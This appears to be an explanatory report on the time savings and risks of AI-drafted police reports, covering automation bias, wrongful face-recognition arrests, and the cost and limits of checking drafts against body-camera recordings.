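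Only a few people did the observed tasks, so the exact times matter less than how much the results varied between tasks. A civil servant who uses Copilot mostly for summaries may be right to say it saves time, while a colleague who uses it for spreadsheets could be losing time. A single average for "office work" hides this difference, as does asking whether Copilot is helpful overall. Like the police figures, these results concern software from 2024, and current models are much better at spreadsheets.

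Scientists report a much larger saving. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Nobody timed them, and their answers depend on whether they were thinking of tasks they already did or new ones. A scientist who spent an afternoon on an analysis that would have taken two days by hand could count that as a saving of a day and a half, even if they would never have done it without AI.

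The same scientists' answers suggest that some of the time was not free for finishing other work. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. AI may be helping them produce ideas faster than they can test them, much as programmers produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

### A real saving can still fall short of the belief

| Setting | Date | Tool | Believed effect | Measured effect |
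|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports, Manchester | Mid-2024 | Draft One | 48% of users said it saved time | 2% less time (20% less to 20% more) |
| Clinical notes, one US health system | Published 2024 | DAX Copilot | 47% reported less time on records at home, against 15% without it | No significant gain for the group |
| Clinical notes, randomised trial | 2024–25 | Nabla and DAX Copilot | No comparable estimate | 9.5% less time with Nabla, 1.7% less with DAX |
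| British civil service | Late 2024 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 26 minutes saved a day | Faster on some tasks, slower on Excel analysis |
| Experienced developers | Early 2025 | Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 | 20% less time | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| Returning developers | From August 2025 | Late-2025 tools | No average published | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| New developers | From August 2025 | Late-2025 tools | No average published | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
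| Technical workers | Early 2026 | Various | 3 times as fast, work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much | Not measured |
| Social scientists | From March 2026 | Claude Code | No comparable estimate | 14% more projects started, no more papers |
| Scientists | 2026 | Various | Nearly 7 hours saved a week | Not measured |

Only the early-2025 trial reports both the perceived and the measured effect for the same people in the same unit. It is also the only one in the table with clear signs that AI slowed people down. The later, more favourable results don't show that the gap has closed, because people's beliefs about AI's benefits can rise as the tools improve. METR's respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

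A gap between perceived and actual savings also matters when the tool does save time. Suppose a department spends 100 hours a week on reports, and its officers believe AI saves 30% of that time when it actually saves 10%. Buying the tool may be a good decision, but if the chief moves 30 hours' worth of staff to other duties, the department will be 20 hours short every week.

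## Trust and reliance: when confidence in AI becomes over-reliance

An officer can be wrong about how much time an AI tool saves and still be careful with what it writes. Suppose officer A believes Draft One saves 15 minutes per report, but spends 15 minutes comparing each draft with the recording. A saves no time, but few of the software's mistakes get into A's reports. Officer B holds the same belief, signs every draft after a glance and does save 15 minutes, but doesn't know whether the reports are accurate.

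The developers in METR's early-2025 trial were more like A, since they overrated AI's speed but rejected most of its suggestions. A police department that measures no time saving may therefore have officers who check the AI's drafts carefully. If a department measures a large saving, it should find out whether its officers still read the drafts.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action

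Trusting a tool means expecting it to help with a task when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Relying on it means acting on its output. An officer may distrust Draft One but still sign a draft unread at the end of a double shift, while another who trusts it may rewrite every draft out of habit. A survey about trust therefore can't show what officers do with the drafts.

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where managers or designers automate a task without enough thought for the people who will work with the result. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused automation when they failed to step in after a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground. Disuse occurred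 in paper mills when some operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Complacency means monitoring a tool less closely than its error rate warrants, often after a long run without trouble. Quinn said on the RTI International podcast that people watch a new tool's output carefully at first, then "get comfy". This is a practitioner's opinion rather than a measurement, but it matches the human-factors research.

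Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. For example, an officer might forget to report that a suspect was sweating because the draft doesn't mention it. In a commission error, someone follows the tool despite better evidence against it. For example, an officer might keep a threat from the draft in the report even though the recording contains no threat.

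An early experiment showed that people can do worse with a good but imperfect aid than with no aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave people a simulated flight task, with or without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The people without the computer made fewer errors. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic simulator. Trained pilots might have done better, but the students without the computer had no training either. Those students had only the flight instruments, so they had to keep looking at them.

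### How to count over-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these concepts, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. To measure either, researchers must know which advice was right. In this invented example, an officer reviews 100 factual statements in AI drafts:

| | Officer keeps it | Officer changes it | Total |
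|---|---|---|---|
| Statement is right | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Statement is wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |

over-reliance = wrong statements kept ÷ all wrong statements = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

under-reliance = right statements changed ÷ all right statements = 9 ÷ 90 = 10%

The six surviving errors are also 6% of all statements, or 7% of those the officer kept. Both figures are small mainly because the tool is usually right. Only the 60% figure measures how badly the officer did at catching mistakes.

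The officer kept 87% of the statements, but this share alone does not measure over-reliance, because it would be the same if every statement the officer kept were correct.

Appropriate reliance requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. A simple measure is the share of right statements kept minus the share of wrong ones kept, which here is 90% − 60% = 30 percentage points. An officer who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero.

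*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, found that the same group of people rejected some correct AI advice and followed some wrong advice. The AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. That means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and followed about 61% of the wrong advice. If each trial had one correct answer, participants were right at most 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI.

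The experiment also compared several ways of presenting the advice. People followed 67.8% of right advice and 56.2% of wrong advice with one version of the interface, and 77.4% and 64.6% with another. The gap between the two rates only grew from about 12 to 13 percentage points, so the change made people follow advice more often but left them barely better at telling right advice from wrong.

Measuring over-reliance also requires a baseline, because people make mistakes without AI. In an experiment reported in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and paid online participants made decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and online participants 76% of the time. *AI Knows Best?* counts all of these answers as over-reliance, including any that people would have got wrong anyway. People who saw no AI suggestions were wrong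 significantly less often, so the wrong labels caused some of the errors, but not all of them.

The tutors' expertise seems to have helped them resist bad advice, but only modestly. Their advantage over the online participants was no longer significant when the AI gave written reasons without highlighting the relevant text.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Most of the experiments with professionals come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. The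 other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

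These averages cover all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted fall of 14.4 points in correct leading diagnoses means a fall of about 29 points on the cases with wrong advice. The doctors who received that advice would still have reached the right leading diagnosis in about 62% of those cases. Many of them either recognised the error or never used the advice.

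The trial had no group without AI, so it is hard to say how much of the damage was automation bias. The doctors who received a wrong recommendation were exposed to an error, but they also missed out on the correct recommendation that the other group received. Suppose doctors would diagnose 75% of these cases correctly on their own, 90% with correct advice and 62% with wrong advice. Of the 28-point difference between correct and wrong advice, 15 points would come from the missing correct advice and only 13 from the error. The trial shows that trained doctors do much worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, even when they are free to ignore it, but not how much worse they do than with no advice.

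A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Doctors who also saw warnings about the reliability of the advice scored 7.6 points higher, so some of the others probably accepted errors they could have caught.

Radiologists have shown larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from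 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

This comparison also combines the harm from false suggestions with the loss of help from correct ones. But few radiologists would classify only a fifth of ordinary mammograms correctly on their own, so the false suggestions almost certainly misled many of them. Experience gave valuable but far from full protection, reducing the fall from 60 points to 37. In real use, the AI should be wrong much less often than in 12 of 40 cases.

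*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-ray images, isolates the harm better because it recorded each person's diagnosis before and after the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the average change in accuracy is:

13.4p − 4.8(1 − p)

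This is positive whenever p is above about 26%. For students, who gained 13.0 points from right feedback and lost 9.6 from wrong feedback, the threshold is about 42%. Any useful tool should be right more often than that, so users can show some automation bias and still benefit greatly overall. However, the calculation weights all errors equally, although a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary second scan.

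Those people may have resisted the AI's errors partly because they had already committed to an answer. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. The effect on doctors was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

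Draft One uses this riskier order, since the officer usually reads a complete narrative before writing anything. But the officer was at the scene, whereas a doctor in an experiment knows only what is in the case description or image. No published experiment seems to have planted errors in draft narratives to test whether the order or the officer's firsthand knowledge matters more.

### Better scores, same overconfidence

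People can also over-rely on AI because they misjudge how well they are doing with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test with ChatGPT-4o. On average, they solved 13.0 correctly but thought they had solved 16.5. In an earlier study, 3,543 people without AI averaged 9.5 correct answers.

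The participants also estimated that they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI, so they believed it had gained them 4.9 correct answers. The comparison with the earlier study suggests a gain of about 3.5. The perception-performance gap is therefore 1.4 questions, although this depends on the two samples being alike.

Fernandes and colleagues concluded from this first study that AI users were about twice as biased about their own performance as people without AI. In their second study, they recruited their own comparison group and offered extra pay for accurate self-assessment. The results did not support this conclusion.

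| Second study | Without AI (207 people) | With AI (245 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Average estimate of own score | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Confidence in wrong answers, from 0 to 100 | 73 | 83 |

AI raised scores by 3.6 and estimates by 3.5, so AI users overestimated themselves about as much as everyone else. The study is good evidence that better performance doesn't correct overconfidence, but not that AI makes people's estimates of their scores less accurate.

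The confidence ratings are more worrying for anyone who has to catch errors. People using AI rated their confidence at 83 when they were wrong and 86 when they were right, so their confidence was almost no guide to which answers needed checking. People without AI were little better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but they were less confident in the wrong ones, and people usually check an answer because they doubt it.

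In the first study, 59% of participants described a high level of trust in ChatGPT, typically pasting in the question and accepting the answer. This strategy had some merit, because ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 correct answers, slightly more than the people using it.

Participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more, and did not score any higher. The correlation between self-rated understanding and overestimation was about 0.2 in both studies, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Because participants assessed their own knowledge, those inclined to overrate their test scores may also have overrated their understanding of AI. That would produce the correlation even if real knowledge did not make people overestimate more.

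Given this finding, a chief shouldn't assume that the department's AI enthusiast is the best judge of a tool. But the finding doesn't mean that training makes officers worse at using AI. Evidence on whether teaching helps is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model, but it cites a 2025 study in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on wrong ChatGPT answers.

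AI can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing depended on accuracy, people with AI answered more questions, got fewer right and were more confident than people without it. Rewards for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

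Current tools are wrong much less often than the advice in those experiments, so the loss of accuracy is probably not typical. But reluctance to leave a question open could still matter in a police report, where "I did not see who struck first" may be the most important sentence.

Reassurance from an AI can make people more confident without giving them any new evidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, some trainees changed how confident they were without changing their reading of the mammogram. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

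### Arrests based on a face-recognition match

The best-documented cases of police over-reliance on AI involve face recognition. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs, often mug shots, and returns the people who look most like the suspect. It can return a list even if the suspect isn't in the database, so police policies usually treat a match as a lead to investigate, not an identification.

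The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how a St. Louis detective used facial recognition software to search for a man who had helped beat a security guard on a train platform. The image was blurred, and a hood and surgical mask hid part of the man's face. One of the software's suggestions was Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the scene. City policy warned officers not to base any decision on a match alone. Detectives showed photographs to the victim, who had a brain injury and said he remembered very little, and steered him from another man's picture to Gatlin's. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly for cutting off an ankle monitor while on release, before prosecutors dropped the charges in 2024. The lead detective agreed in court that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

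The victim's choice added very little to the software's match, though it looked like separate evidence. Because the software selects people who resemble the suspect, a witness may well pick the person it selected, guilty or not. An officer who compares the two photographs and sees a likeness adds little for the same reason. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, a 2026 article for the ACLU, write that line-ups tainted in this way led to at least seven wrongful arrests.

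They list 14 people whom American police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after false matches. In several cases, a simple check would have raised serious doubts. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, and Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over a bank fraud in Maryland, though she lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland.

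Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective, whom Osorio accuses of relying solely on a facial recognition match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge did not rule on whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

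### What the arrests prove without a denominator

These cases show that innocent people have gone to jail after officers treated a match as enough for an arrest, and that written policies did not prevent it. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many arrests have been based on matches. Fourteen wrongful arrests would be 1.4% of 1,000 such arrests but 0.014% of 100,000. The true number of wrongful arrests is also unknown, because police seldom disclose that they used the software.

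The Washington Post came closest to a systematic count. It identified 75 departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Only 23 departments' records were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. At 15 of those 23 departments, officers had arrested someone without any independent evidence linking that person to the crime.

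That is the share of departments that made at least one such arrest, not the share of arrests. The 23 may also differ from departments that kept poor records or refused to share them. Still, if nearly two-thirds of the 23 did this, the practice isn't confined to a few rogue detectives.

According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, Miami police ran 2,500 searches with the software between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. About 7% of searches therefore led to an arrest. The 136 or more arrests that did not lead to a conviction were not necessarily wrongful, since prosecutors drop cases for many reasons and some cases may still have been open. A conviction also does not prove that the match was right, because innocent people sometimes plead guilty.

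It is also unclear whether trust in the software caused the bad arrests. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* blames lax police work as well as automation bias. Jason Vernau's case supports that view. The software correctly identified him as the man in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, and officers never checked the time of the transaction. Police also arrested people on weak eyewitness evidence long before face recognition existed.

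Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving detectives identical leads and telling some that the lead came from software and others that it came from a person. If detectives investigated both equally badly, the software would not be the main problem. There is some evidence that software has an effect of its own from a 2012 fingerprint study, described by The Washington Post, in which examiners were more likely to declare a false match when the print appeared at the top of a computer's list.

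### When following the AI is the better choice

Professionals sometimes trust a machine less than a colleague. In breast screening, two people often read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study, replaced the first reader with AI. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from the AI instead of a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a human first reader (85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the setting the researchers chose, and the second readers' scepticism only partly offset them.

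Doctors can also gain too little from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model. These doctors did not diagnose significantly better than those using conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it (interval 2 to 30). Some doctors may have rejected its good advice, and others may not have known how to get it. An essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people working with AI.

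That argument applies less well to police reports, because the officer knows things that the recording doesn't contain. But as the tools improve, an officer who changes a draft's account of the recording will more often replace a correct statement with a wrong one. Someone who learned to distrust the 2024 software may now rely too little on newer versions.

Better tools can also make over-reliance look worse while reports get safer, as in this invented example:

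| Per 1,000 drafts | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 100 | 10 |
| Share of those errors that officers miss | 40% | 80% |
| Serious errors in signed reports | 40 | 8 |

The rate of over-reliance doubles because officers have less reason to stay alert and the remaining errors are harder to spot. But the number of serious errors in signed reports falls by four-fifths, so a chief who looked only at the over-reliance rate would wrongly conclude that the new tool was more dangerous.

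The eight remaining errors could still do more harm per case than the old ones. An officer who has read hundreds of accurate drafts may sincerely defend a false statement in court, and a prosecutor who has come to trust the reports may not ask for the recording.

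## Checking AI output: what it costs and what it misses

Officers can keep errors out of signed reports only by spending some of the time that the tool saved. An AI draft therefore saves an officer time on a narrative only if:

prompting + waiting + reading + checking + correcting < writing unaided

Prompting includes choosing the recording and adding details, and correcting includes adding whatever the draft left out. Waiting counts only if the officer can't do anything useful in the meantime. Reading, checking and correcting make up the verification cost, the time and attention needed to find and correct errors in an AI's output.

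In its guide to Draft One, Axon tells officers to discard a draft if they believe revising it would take longer than writing the narrative themselves. To follow that advice, an officer has to forecast both times, and METR's study of developers showed that experienced people can be bad at such forecasts.

The numbers below are invented. They describe one narrative about an incident with a 40-minute recording. An officer could write the narrative from memory in 30 minutes.

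| Minutes spent on | Draft skimmed | Draft read closely | Draft compared with the footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Waiting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Checking the recording | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Correcting | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 7 | 18 | 42 |
| Saving | 23 | 12 | −12 |

Checking the AI's output against the recording takes 20 minutes at double speed and turns up more to correct, so the most careful officer would have finished sooner without AI.

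The last column is unfair to the tool if the officer would have watched the footage anyway. Writing by hand would then take 50 minutes, and the AI would save 8. Many officers are free to watch it. Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), in *Law and (rec)order*, cite data on fifty of the largest American police departments, most of which gave officers unrestricted access to their footage. (This is Delene Adams, a psychologist in Sydney, not the Ian Adams who ran the Manchester trial.)

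Better models should reduce the time spent on corrections, but an officer can't know that a draft is free of errors without reading it.

### What a reader can't catch from the text

| What exposes the error | Example |
|---|---|
| The draft itself | A suspect in handcuffs drives away |
| The audio | A woman said there were no threats, and the draft describes one |
| The video | The driver's hands were shaking, but nobody mentioned it |
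| The officer's memory | The officer smelled alcohol, or saw someone outside the camera's view |

Close reading helps reviewers find contradictions and absurdities, but they are unlikely to notice a false statement that sounds normal. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University that produced police reports with three kinds of generative AI. In one assault case, the researchers' input recorded that the victim was not taken to a medical facility but gave no reason. The AI wrote that the victim had refused to go. A sergeant would have no reason to question that sentence, though it could make the injuries seem less serious.

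The same team asked experienced officers to correct reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that the suspect was holding a knife. The memo gives no counts. The officers had no training in editing AI text and were taking part in a university exercise. They also had not attended the incidents, so they could not check the reports against memory. The results are therefore better evidence of what a supervisor would miss than of what the reporting officer would miss.

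Some errors matter even when they have nothing to do with the alleged crime. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, described an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. If an officer swears that such a report is accurate, a defence lawyer can prove that it isn't and raise the error whenever that officer testifies.

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) explains how one detail invented by AI can do harm whether the evidence is weak or strong. It might make weak evidence look strong enough for a charge. In a strong case, the defence might find the invented detail and use it to cast doubt on a truthful witness.

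Omissions are the hardest errors to find because there is no sentence to question. Dowd (2026), in *Your officers are already using AI for reports*, imagines a sergeant reviewing a draft report of a vehicle stop that vaguely describes the driver's "nervous behavior." The footage shows shaking hands and glances towards the centre console, which the draft left out. The sergeant could find this omission because the vague phrase was a clue and the camera had recorded the missing details. If the officer had smelled alcohol and forgotten to write it down, the footage would not have shown it.

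Dowd, a retired police chief, suggests that when an officer's writing suddenly improves, the supervisor should ask the officer to explain the incident aloud, to find out whether the officer knows what the report contains. The conversation could also reveal what the report leaves out, if the officer speaks without looking at it. It would take a few minutes, much less than replaying a long recording.

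### Reading the draft may change the memory

When nobody spoke a fact aloud and the camera missed it, the officer may have only memory to check the draft against. But the officer normally reads the draft first, and false information that people encounter after an event can change their memory of it.

*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 432 people. They read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report on it that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details made their memory of the incident significantly worse and changed how they perceived it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

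Those participants had only read about the incident, whereas an officer has lived through it and often writes the report on the same shift, so the officer's memory should be harder to distort. But officers probably identify with the police more than most people do, and they could confuse the incident with the many similar ones they have attended. The experiment shows that an AI report can contaminate memory, but it didn't measure how often this happens to officers.

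Watching the footage helps only partly. In *Believing is Seeing*, Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) showed people body-camera footage, an officer's report with misleading information, or both. According to Discover, the false report misled people even when the footage did not support it. Someone who already believes the report may watch the footage without noticing the discrepancy.

Footage can also make people drop true details, even when their statements improve overall. In the Sydney experiment, 97 students wore a chest camera while watching a theft in virtual reality. A week later they wrote statements, and half of them watched their own recording before finishing. Those who watched it reported 42 to 47 correct details on average, compared with 29 for the others. About 98% of what they wrote was accurate, compared with about 90% for the others.

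However, only 4% of their correct details were things the camera had missed, compared with 8% for students who did not watch. Multiplying the averages gives about 1.8 such details per statement for students who watched and 2.3 for those who did not. The loss is small compared with the 13 or more correct details gained, but the recording cannot supply the lost details. The camera missed them partly because the students' heads pointed, on average, 38 degrees away from their chests.

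An AI draft based on audio could have a similar effect, since officers might hesitate to add what the draft doesn't mention. This worry is reasonable, but the Sydney experiment tested only the effect of footage.

### What Draft One's safeguards test

Axon's guide, in its March 2026 edition, describes four safeguards in the software.

| Safeguard | What it proves | Can a department turn it off? | How an officer could get past it without checking |
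|---|---|---|---|
| Bracketed blanks | The officer dealt with the gaps that the software marked | The guide lists no setting for this | Delete them |
| Obvious errors | The officer found some absurd sentences | Yes, it is optional | Look only for absurd sentences |
| Minimum edits | The officer changed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words | Yes, or make it a reminder that officers can ignore | Move paragraphs around |
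| Signed acknowledgement | The officer typed a name under a statement | The guide lets departments reword it, but lists no way to remove it | Type the name |

The blanks address only the omissions the software can predict. It can leave a blank for a date of birth because most reports need one, but it can't detect that the officer smelled alcohol. An officer can't submit a report that still contains a blank, but as EFF points out, deleting one takes no time. The report then looks finished even though the fact is still missing.

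One of the inserted errors, for example, is a sentence about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. An officer who deletes that sentence has looked at the page, but may not have compared any of it with the recording. The Federation of American Scientists memo also says these sentences are probably too different from real AI errors to be a good test, though it recommends checking whether they are.

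A minimum number of edits measures effort rather than accuracy. In a 400-word draft, the 10% setting requires changes to 40 words. An officer who corrects "he threatened her" to "he never threatened her" has fixed the most important error by adding one word, but must still change 39 more. Moving words counts as a change, so the officer could meet the requirement by rearranging paragraphs. The requirement will become more of a nuisance as drafts improve, because officers will have to rewrite more text that was already right and might introduce mistakes.

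The signature makes the officer responsible, which may encourage some officers to read more carefully, but it doesn't show which ones did. In one version of the product, officers can also copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before they have to sign.

When a department creates a new category of user, Axon's software by default doesn't let those users play recordings, though they can read transcripts and use Draft One. Unless an administrator changes this, officers in that category could sign a report without being able to hear whether the transcript was right.

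Axon's guide explains how the safeguards work but offers no evidence that they reduce errors. According to EFF's 2025 investigation, Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a software bug had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times. The safeguards may still be useful, since a deliberately inserted error, such as a sentence about a squirrel, may remind a tired officer to slow down. A department could test a safeguard by turning it on for a random half of its officers and comparing both groups' signed reports with the recordings.

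### Ways to make people check

General warnings take little effort, but they may change people's opinions of AI more than their use of it. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people who read a misleading AI-generated article. A warning beforehand reduced people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer did not help either, but correcting the specific false claims did reduce the article's influence.

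A review by the IPIE, an international panel of researchers, found more benefit from warnings. According to Tech Policy Press, the review found that short explanations, reminders that AI makes errors and prompts to think about accuracy lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, that moves a typical rating from the 50th percentile to between the 43rd and the 33rd. Both findings can be true, because a reader can find an article somewhat less credible and still reason from its false claims.

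Warnings may work better when people have a memory of their own to consult. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, showed 309 people four similar videos of surveillance missions and then gave them false details about what they had seen. Participants who were warned afterwards accepted fewer of the false details in a recognition test. Officers who attend many burglaries or traffic stops are in a similar position. The closest of these results to checking AI output at work comes from the trial in which doctors scored 7.6 points higher when they saw warnings about the AI's reliability.

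Finding the specific false claims in a draft is the officer's job, so a police department can't correct them itself. It can, however, ask officers to look for errors rather than just review the draft. Spearing and colleagues tested both this instruction and watching the footage, and found them "largely effective" against false details. The same team called the protection "partial" in *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, a conference abstract from May 2026. It seems safer for departments to plan for partial protection.

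Checking could be faster if each important statement in a draft linked to the relevant seconds of the recording. An officer could then check eight statements at 45 seconds each in 6 minutes, instead of spending 20 minutes replaying the whole recording. If corrections took another 10 minutes, the total in the earlier example would be 26 minutes, so a fairly careful check would still save 4 minutes.

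Draft One already displays the transcript beside the draft. Axon also sells Brief One, which summarises recordings and marks "moments of interest" in them (Axon newsletter, 2025). Links from AI-generated claims to the recording would help people outside the police too. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) argues that anyone who wants to contest such a claim needs to know which part of the recording it came from.

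But a link helps only if someone opens it and reads or listens carefully. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that legal research tools often cite cases that don't support the point they're cited for. Readers might be less suspicious of a claim with a link than of one without, and anything the AI left out has no link to open.

Delays are a cruder method. Software could block submission of a report until the draft has been open for five minutes. An officer who writes 45 reports a month could wait as much as 3 hours and 45 minutes in total, and could spend that time on a phone instead of reading the drafts.

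Planted errors would be more useful if they resembled real ones, such as a wrong time or a statement attributed to the wrong person. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests using them to monitor how well officers edit. They could also give an estimate of how many real errors remain. If officers catch a share c of the planted errors and correct f real ones, then:

real errors left ≈ f × (1 − c) ÷ c

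Suppose officers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and correct 30 real ones in the same drafts. If the real errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, officers caught about 60% of those too, and about 20 remain. But if the planted errors are as obvious as a squirrel, officers might catch all 100, and the estimate would be zero remaining errors however many false threats they had missed.

Realistic planted errors are also dangerous, because any that officers miss could end up in a criminal case. The software would have to remove any remaining planted errors before the report is filed. A department could avoid the risk by running the exercise on old cases during training, though officers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual.

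### Letting the officer begin and end the writing

On the RTI International podcast, Ian Adams proposed a different division of labour called "middle-to-middle". The officer begins with an outline, handwritten notes or a dictated account. The AI turns this into organised prose, and the officer reads and edits every sentence. The officer records what they saw and thought before the AI writes anything, which should reduce omissions and the risk of contaminating the officer's memory.

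Adams also thinks this would help officers remember the case. He argued that a sergeant asked about two reports a year later would remember their own better than another officer's. That is plausible, but an officer who reviews an AI draft was present at the incident, so they may forget less than Adams's comparison suggests.

Adams offered this as a suggestion and cited no trial of it. The Sydney experiment gives some reason for caution. Half of the students wrote a statement before watching either their own footage or an unrelated video, but writing first did not significantly affect the accuracy or completeness of their final statements, and it did not protect the details that the camera had missed. Students who wrote first and then watched their own footage deleted an average of 2.3 correct details from their statements but added 10.5 correct ones, so they still benefited overall.

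The deletions suggest that officers should keep their first account instead of overwriting it. They could then compare it with the finished report and ask why anything is missing. Draft One can work from an officer's narration without any recording, if the department allows it, but Axon doesn't store the narration. Handwritten notes would survive, and keeping them is less work than keeping every AI draft, which also raises legal questions.

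The time needed might be modest. If the officer dictates an account for 8 minutes, waits 1, reads for 5 and edits for 6, the total is 20 minutes, 10 fewer than writing the example report by hand. These figures are also invented, and a trial would need to measure accuracy as well as time.

### When checking uses up the saving

If officers have to check everything, there may seem to be little point in using AI. For some reports this objection is right. In the example, a full comparison with the recording takes 22 minutes plus half the recording's length, so it saves time only when the recording is shorter than 16 minutes:

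22 + R ÷ 2 < 30, so R < 16

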